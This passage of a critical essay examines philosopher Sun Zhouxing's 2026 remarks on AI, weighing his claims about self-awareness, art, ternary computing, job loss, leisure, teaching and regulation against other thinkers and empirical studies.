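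Sun also tells Su that self-awareness means knowing that I am looking at you, not just looking at you. This resembles a respectable theory of consciousness, in which a mental state is conscious when the person in that state has a further thought about it. He then loosens the definition, saying that if self-awareness is feedback on one's own behaviour, AI has it, because AI can take feedback and learn. By that standard a thermostat is self-aware, since it responds to warmth from the heating it controls. Feedback was the central subject of *Cybernetics*, and Wiener found it in many machines that nobody thought conscious. Sun would do better to keep his first definition and ask whether an AI system has accurate knowledge of its own states.

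Even then he would be contradicting Nicolelis. If self-awareness is feedback, a digital computer can have it, and the fields in the white matter are unnecessary. Sun apparently did not notice that the theory he used in November conflicts with the one he praised in July.

Wang Defeng (王德峰, 2026), a philosopher at Fudan, takes the opposing view in *复旦哲学王子王德峰：不要让 AI 夺走我们的体会、直觉与决断* ("Fudan's philosophy prince Wang Defeng: don't let AI take away our lived understanding, intuition and decisions"). He was speaking to a management conference, and nothing suggests he had Sun in mind. He says that AI reasons but has never thought, and explains the difference with the English words *question* and *problem*. In his account, AI is superb at answering questions, which arise from missing information or unclear logic, whereas a problem to be solved is a trouble that someone is actually in.

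Wang argues that people start thinking when something blocks what they are doing. In his example, he reaches for the small knife on his key ring to cut a sheet of paper, but it isn't there. He only then considers what a knife is for, realizes he needs something sharp, and cuts the paper with a ruler. This resembles Heidegger's view that people notice a tool as a thing mainly when it breaks or goes missing. Wang adds that thinking needs intuition to find where the trouble lies, lived understanding, and decisions about the future, and he considers all three beyond AI.

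As a claim about ability, this is already out of date. The Riemann hypothesis was not a problem that a machine could solve by looking up information in a library. Software agents also often substitute another tool when their usual one is missing, as Wang did with the ruler. Sun has a stronger case if he means that AI is never in trouble itself. The hypothesis bothered mathematicians for generations, and there is no good evidence that it bothered Claude. Sun does not address this difference when he talks about a living body.

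Finally, Sun doubts that people are entitled to judge something so much more powerful than themselves. But people often judge what they could not have done. Go professionals came to see that move 37 was good, and concertgoers who can't write a fugue can tell Bach from his imitators. If Sun were right, he would not be entitled to judge AI creative either. He also tells Su that he is planning an exhibition of paintings by artists and by AI, without labels showing who made which, so he evidently trusts visitors to judge.

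### Hands, ideas and experience

It is unclear whether art can be both beyond digitization and something AI already makes. Sun's remarks to Su give some reason to doubt that it is beyond digitization. He says writing used to have about 85 per cent of the weight among the media of civilization, but doesn't explain how he measured this. He says images and sound have since gained on writing, and all three have become digital in forty years, leaving only one medium.

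The two claims are compatible if one separates the work from the experience of making or seeing it. A painting can become a file, and AI can produce such files. But the file doesn't contain Sun Yao's experience of struggling with the canvas, which he describes to Su as his own. Su's summary of Sun's position supports this reading, because she lists human emotion, life experience and embodied memory as the things he still thinks AI can't replace.

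This removes the contradiction but makes the "last remainder" much smaller than the July headline suggests. Experience of this kind would remain even if nobody ever bought a human painting again. Philosophy is an even weaker example than painting, since most of it reaches readers as words. If a machine wrote a better book on Heidegger than Sun's, its lack of enjoyment in the work would be a weak objection to the book.

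Nicolelis avoids the difficulty by defining art as something only humans make. He opens *The True Creator of Everything* with the art historian Ernst Gombrich's remark that there is really no such thing as art, only artists, and adds that without human brains there would be no art. On that view, a machine's picture isn't art, however good it looks. Sun can't define art this way once he allows that the surprising things AI produces may be art.

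Sun prefers to divide art into handwork and ideas, and says the handwork is gone but the art remains. He thinks artists should stop competing in technique and ask whether they have a great idea that moves people. It doesn't matter to him whether they carry it out by hand or with AI. He cites Joseph Kosuth, a pioneer of conceptual art, whose *One and Three Chairs* (1965) consists of a chair, a photograph of it and a dictionary definition of "chair", none of which calls for skill with a brush. For the same reason, Sun thinks Chinese art schools spend too long on drawing and copying. He says someone without training could make a good film with a video generator, though training may make a person more perceptive.

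But by the standard he set in July, he has this backwards. Gödelian information is continuous and belongs to living tissue, which describes a hand moving a brush far better than an idea. An idea is the part of a work that is easiest to put into words, and language models produce ideas by the thousand. Sun Yao tells Su that AI's artistic concepts may well go beyond the limits of human imagination. Sun Zhouxing partly recognizes the problem, because he also expects handicraft to revive within five to ten years and calls handwork a place where the body's memory settles, though he adds that it matters less and less to civilization.

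He gave a different reason for worry in the Yitiao interview. Artists used to work from "small data", he said, and thought themselves original because they didn't know that others had already done the same thing. Now that a system trained on nearly everything outdoes each of them, he argued, art becomes harder and people therefore need it more. His remark about originality is shrewd, but his conclusion that people need art more doesn't follow, because plenty of things are difficult without anyone needing them.

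A better defence would connect ideas to experience. Readers care about a memoir of illness partly because its author was ill, and a machine that produced the same sentences would not be telling them about its life. The author's identity is part of the memoir's value, however good the prose is. Sun's exhibition without labels would hide who made each picture. It could show whether visitors can tell the pictures apart, but not whether they would still care about a picture after learning that nobody had lived through what it depicts.

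Xu Ben (徐贲, 2026) would still be suspicious. In *AI无法取代人，是一种“修辞性的安慰”吗？* ("Is 'AI cannot replace humans' a 'rhetorical consolation'?"), he criticizes a remark by Jensen Huang of Nvidia that AI doesn't change human purpose and only amplifies human capability. Xu asks whether this means Newton's purpose or that of an addict looking for the next dose at three in the morning. He argues that Aristotle and Kant were describing what people could be at their best, while speakers like Huang assume everyone already has this ideal. Human purpose is then supposed to be both universal and noble, and Xu thinks no real purpose is both.

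He applies the test to his own subject, loneliness. He says one could claim that AI can't replace human loneliness, emptiness and boredom, but asks what that would amount to. The same goes for Sun's appeal to lived experience. Everybody has it, and much of it is dull or miserable, while the great ideas he asks artists for are rare. Something isn't valuable just because AI lacks it. Sun is less open to this charge than Huang, since he tells people plainly that machines will surpass them. But he also tells Su that humanities scholars must find things that nobody can compute in order to defend their disciplines. Because they need that answer so badly, they should check it carefully.

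Xu's test is too severe in ranking lives by how reflective they are. People don't need to be Newton for their experience to matter to them. That experience gives them a reason to keep painting even if a machine paints better, though it won't lead anyone to pay them for it.

### The case for three symbols

Sun's other proposal is to move from binary to ternary, which he thinks would make room for "I don't know" beside yes and no. He wants philosophers and artists to help rebuild the foundations of civilization instead of leaving them to engineers, and he points out that binary is not naturally the best system. In July, Wenhui Bao used a slightly different term, *sanyuanzhi* (三元制), a system of three elements, where Su has *sanjinzhi* (三进制), counting in base three. *Sanyuanzhi* could be about society or logic and need not involve computers. The article meant to explain the idea had apparently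 not appeared by early December 2026.

He is right about the arithmetic. A digit with three possible values carries log₂ 3, or about 1.585, bits of information, against one bit for a binary digit. Ternary numbers are therefore shorter, but each digit needs a component with three states instead of two. One standard measure of the hardware required multiplies the number of digits by the number of states per digit. Writing numbers up to *N* in base *b* takes about ln *N* / ln *b* digits, so this measure is proportional to *b* / ln *b*. That ratio is 2.885 for base 2 and 2.731 for base 3, so ternary needs about 5 per cent less hardware by this measure. For numbers up to a million, binary needs 20 digits and ternary 13, which gives totals of 40 and 39.

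Mathematicians have admired base three for other reasons too. In *三生万物* ("Three gives birth to all things"), an article in the Chinese magazine *Mathematical Culture*, Wan Jingyou (万精油) argues for balanced ternary, whose digits are −1, 0 and 1. Negative numbers can be written in it without a minus sign. Engineers at Moscow State University built a working balanced ternary computer, the Setun, in 1958, and a factory made about fifty. Binary became the standard anyway, largely because a circuit can tell "on" from "off" more reliably than it can tell three levels apart, a difference the cost measure doesn't include.

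None of this bears on how people think. Two bits have four combinations, which is enough to represent "yes", "no" and "I don't know". Ordinary databases run on binary chips and distinguish true, false and unknown. In 2024 researchers at Microsoft trained language models whose internal weights take only the values −1, 0 and 1, and those also run on binary chips. Conversely, a ternary computer could run a program that allows only yes and no.

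Ternary also wouldn't help computers capture Gödelian information, which Sun discussed in the same lecture. Three symbols are as discrete as two, and a computer can translate any ternary text into binary without loss, so if binary can't capture life experience, ternary can't either. His complaint makes more sense as advice about argument, which is good advice and doesn't require a new number system: people should admit ignorance more often and stop forcing every matter into two camps.

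## What does he tell people and governments to do?

Sun predicts far more than he advises. He wants society to share its wealth with people who lose their jobs, and philosophy and art to help them live with their free time. He tells individuals to relax and to speak up. Much of this advice depends on his forecast about work.

### Jobs

Sun tells Yitiao that the first jobs to go will be repetitive ones, such as assembly-line and cashier work, and those that consist mainly of calculating and weighing things up, such as accounting, valuation and programming. His main example is China's bank tellers, who he says number two or three million and once had a rather glamorous job. That number is probably too high, because Chinese banks had only about four million employees of all kinds in the late 2010s. Tellers are also a poor example of what AI does, since phone payments hurt them before AI did.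 In the United States, cash machines spread from the 1970s, but the number of tellers kept growing for decades because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them, and it fell only when customers moved online.

He also mentions, without naming a source, a claim that AI will replace 80 per cent of jobs. He doesn't know when this will happen, but he is sure it will. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel said something similar to the news agency AFP in 2023. A better-known 80 per cent figure comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and colleagues, 2023), which estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80 per cent of American workers. That is a much weaker claim than saying AI will replace their jobs.

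By November 2026 Sun no longer talks about which jobs will go first. He tells Su that technology leaders comfort people with the promise of new jobs, as in every earlier industrial revolution, and adds, "I don't believe it." He argues that AI's replacement of people is total, and more thorough than that brought by steam or electricity, because so many things no longer need people at all.

There is a good argument for this. Earlier machines mostly took over muscle work, and displaced workers could move into jobs that needed language or judgement. AI competes for those jobs too, and it may compete for any new ones. But Sun's own plans include new work. He says the humanities will have the important task of "idea design" (观念设计), and he wants to write about philosophical counselling, which somebody would have to provide. These jobs are unlikely to absorb two million bank tellers, but they are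 inconsistent with total replacement.

Early measurements partly support him. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found that employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20 per cent between late 2022 and July 2025, while older developers kept their jobs. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) looked at 11 occupations in Denmark, including accountants, programmers and teachers, and found almost no effect on pay or hours through 2024. Some workers had new tasks; some teachers, for example, now check whether a chatbot did the homework.

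AI has improved so much since then that the Danish result is weak evidence against a forecast. The American result suggests that Sun was right to name programmers, but that the harm starts with people trying to enter a profession. A government that counts only redundancies would miss this harm, because it can happen without anyone losing a job.

### Wealth and free time

Sun tells Su that two difficult questions follow: how to organize a general state of leisure, and who will protect the unemployed. He says society will also have to redistribute its wealth. Welfare states have already prepared for this, he says, and he believes China is preparing too. He has some grounds for that belief, since Yicai reported on 3 November 2026 that the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, was closely watching AI's effect on employment. The commission had also set out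 measures in response, emphasizing basic social security for everyone.

"Prepared" is still too generous, because unemployment insurance generally assumes that most people work and that those who don't will soon find work. China's scheme pays for at most two years and covers only about a third of the country's workers. Contributions come out of payrolls, so they would shrink just as claims rose.

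Sun doesn't say who should pay instead. A government could tax company profits or computing power, or hold shares in AI companies. Taxing profits would help little in a country whose people lose their jobs to a foreign company's AI. He also doesn't say whether people should receive money or services, or whether they would have to do anything in return.

In the interviews Sun asks how to share the wealth afterwards but not who should own the AI. This omission is surprising because he has written on Marx, for whom the distribution of wealth depends on who owns the machines. Sun's 2019 article connects Marx's critique of technology with his critique of capital and of alienated labour. The painter Sun Yao is more careful about the order of events. He tells Su that he would welcome liberation from being a tool, but that society must first work out how to support people like him without sales.

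Sun Zhouxing is more interested in what people would do all day. He expects an "age of long life and boredom" (长生无聊时代), in which people would use philosophy and art to plan long lives, create new kinds of pleasure and meet spiritual needs. Job losses could explain the boredom, but the long life would have to come from biotechnology, and he hasn't decided whether he supports gene editing. *Changsheng* (长生) is also the old word for the Daoist search for immortality. Sun presumably now means longer lives that still end, since he equated immortality through AI with extinction when Jiang reported on him.

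The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *The Makropulos Case* (1973) that an endless life would become unbearably boring, because a person with a settled character would eventually have done everything they could care about. Even if he was right, few people would reach that point in 120 years, but people without work could be bored within the first month.

*Marienthal* (1933), by Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel, describes a similar case in an Austrian village whose factory had closed. The villagers had far more time than before, but they borrowed only about half as many books from the library. They were also poor and worried, so a decent income might have made a difference. Still, the books were there and people didn't want them, which counts against a plan to fill idle lives with art and philosophy.

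Cheng Lesong (程乐松, 2026), who heads Peking University's philosophy department, gives a more ordinary example in *不要过一种"二手生活"* ("Don't live a 'second-hand life'"), an interview with the Economic Observer (经济观察报). A washing machine saves time, he says, but its owner will probably spend that time watching short videos while it runs. He also remembers making dumplings as a child, when his father prepared the dough, he rolled out the wrappers, his mother filled them, and they talked the whole time. Then shops began to sell ready-made wrappers. Cheng doesn't want to give up his washing machine, but Sun's plan lacks the kind of shared work Cheng describes. People often enjoy each other's company because they have something useful to do together, and new pleasures may not replace that.

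### Teaching and cognitive outsourcing

Sun expects his own profession to shrink. He tells Yitiao that he taught one course to a little over 1,000 students in seven or eight years. After it went on the online platform Chaoxing (超星), 50,000 students signed up each year, or about 200,000 in four years. He no longer gives the course, and he asks whether the world still needs so many teachers.

This is evidence about online video courses, not AI. Students can also sign up without learning much. Many Chinese universities give credit for such courses, and some students leave the videos running while they do something else. Lectures are the easiest part of teaching to copy, but someone still has to notice when a student is lost. AI tutors can now do some of that, which would have been a better argument for Sun's conclusion.

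He also says that university students no longer read, because more than 10 per cent of them don't read a single printed book in a year and most of the others read two or three. But by those figures most students do read, and the figures leave out what they read on screens. In the same answer he says that nobody is uneducated any more, because even farmers in remote areas keep learning from their phones. He would need to explain why reading on a phone educates farmers but doesn't count for students.

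In his July 2026 talk, as Shangguan News summarizes it, Sun said that the reader and the writer in learning have both changed. He concluded that people should hold on to questioning, imagination and presentiment (预感), a sense of what is coming, and that art and philosophy are their last shelter. Teachers could set more work that requires students to ask good questions. But students mostly learn to ask them by reading and writing, so a school can't preserve questioning if it hands both over to machines.

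The summary's warning, whoever wrote it, is about shrinking brains, but the evidence that people lose skills is much better than the evidence that they lose brain tissue. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics who had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. Without it, they found growths in 22 per cent of patients, compared with 28 per cent before the AI was introduced. The study was not a randomized trial, so something else may have changed too.

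Students may never acquire the skill in the first place. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school pupils. Those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot later scored 17 per cent lower in an exam without it than pupils who had never had one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), programmers learned an unfamiliar tool and then took a test. Those who had an AI assistant while learning averaged 50 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for those who didn't. Within the AI group, programmers who asked for explanations did better than those who just had the assistant write the code.

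None of these researchers measured a brain. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*. They put electrodes on the scalps of 54 people writing essays and found weaker connections between brain regions in those who used ChatGPT. But electrodes record electrical activity, which changes from moment to moment and doesn't show whether the brain has lost tissue. To show atrophy, researchers would have to scan the same people over several years. Trainee taxi drivers in London gained grey matter while memorizing the city's streets, so the idea isn't absurd, but their gain doesn't show that writing essays with a chatbot shrinks the brain.

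Cheng offers schools a more useful rule than the warning about brains. He accepts letting AI gather knowledge, which saves time, but not letting it replace a person's own judgement. Anyone who mistakes a ready-made summary for their own conclusion is living what he calls a second-hand life. The trials fit this rule fairly well, because the learners who did best still had to work out the answer or understand the explanation. The rule is harder to apply to beginners, who often develop judgement by gathering the material themselves.

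### Advice to individuals

Sun offers Yitiao's readers two pieces of advice, which he presents as reminders to himself. One is to be open, which includes putting up with contradictions, because he says the world is already broken and full of conflict. The other is to relax, or "let be", as he puts it in English, and not to want too much.

"Let be" echoes Heidegger's *Gelassenheit*, usually translated as "releasement". In a 1955 speech in his home town of Messkirch, Heidegger advised people to say both yes and no to technical devices, by using them while staying free enough to let go of them at any moment. He paired this with "openness to the mystery", by which he meant openness to technology's still hidden meaning. Sun's two points follow Heidegger's quite closely, but he leaves out the demanding part, which is to practise a slow, reflective kind of thinking. Heidegger wanted people to do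 this because he feared that calculation would become the only kind of thinking they valued. Without that practice, Sun's advice to "relax" is no different from generic wellness advice.

Sun's failure to limit his own phone time shows how hard it is to say "no." Cheng keeps his phone and computer away from the place where he reads, and he gradually lengthens the time between looks at his phone. Governments can also step in where willpower fails. Since 2021, China has allowed children to play online games for only about three hours in a normal week. But such rules don't always work. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (Zendle and colleagues, 2023) examined an earlier, looser limit from 2019 and found no such reduction.

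Sun calls for citizens to speak up. Most people are only onlookers, he tells Yitiao, but phones let them learn about the newest technology quickly and respond at once. He doesn't say whom they should address. He suggests in the same answer that nobody steers technology, which would mean nobody can act on what citizens say. But companies decide when to release a model, and legislators can decide which tests it has to pass first.

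### Laws and companies

Sun proposes no law, safety test or duty for AI companies in any of these press texts. The two July summaries are too short for us to infer much from that, and Su writes about the art market. But Yitiao's interviewer asked him for a remedy, when designers and artists had begun to accuse AI companies of copying their styles. Sun replied that such complaints won't succeed, because one probably can't find the "subject" responsible, or because that subject is now too powerful. He then said he cared more about how hard art has become.

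He could have given a better reason, which is that copyright generally protects particular works, not styles. Finding someone responsible is not so difficult. In February 2024, for example, the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered a Chinese company to pay damages because its AI service had produced pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero.

The same gap appears in a public lecture Sun gave alongside Wu Guosheng in Beijing in November 2023. According to the Berggruen Institute's *Rupture and Reconstruction*, he named four core technologies of the Anthropocene: nuclear weapons and energy, chemicals that disrupt hormones, AI, and biotechnology. He asked how people should face the technological world and answered that leaving Earth may become inevitable, even if people are reluctant to go. Those who left would presumably still use AI and need rules for it.

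Governments already restrict all four technologies. China banned bisphenol A, which can disrupt hormones, from baby bottles in 2011. Since 2021 its criminal law has punished people who implant gene-edited human embryos, which partly answers the question Sun raises about gene editing. Rules that took effect three months before his lecture require security assessments for many AI services open to the public. These laws may be too weak, but a philosopher who thinks so could identify the specific weaknesses.

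Jiang reports that in 2021 Sun discussed Henry Kissinger's essay *How the Enlightenment Ends* (2018), including its warning that it will be "too late" if philosophy and the humanities don't advance before AI reaches a certain level. Kissinger went further than Sun by suggesting that the American president appoint a commission of eminent thinkers to help develop a national vision for AI. A similar Chinese commission would give philosophers like Sun a practical task and citizens someone to speak to.
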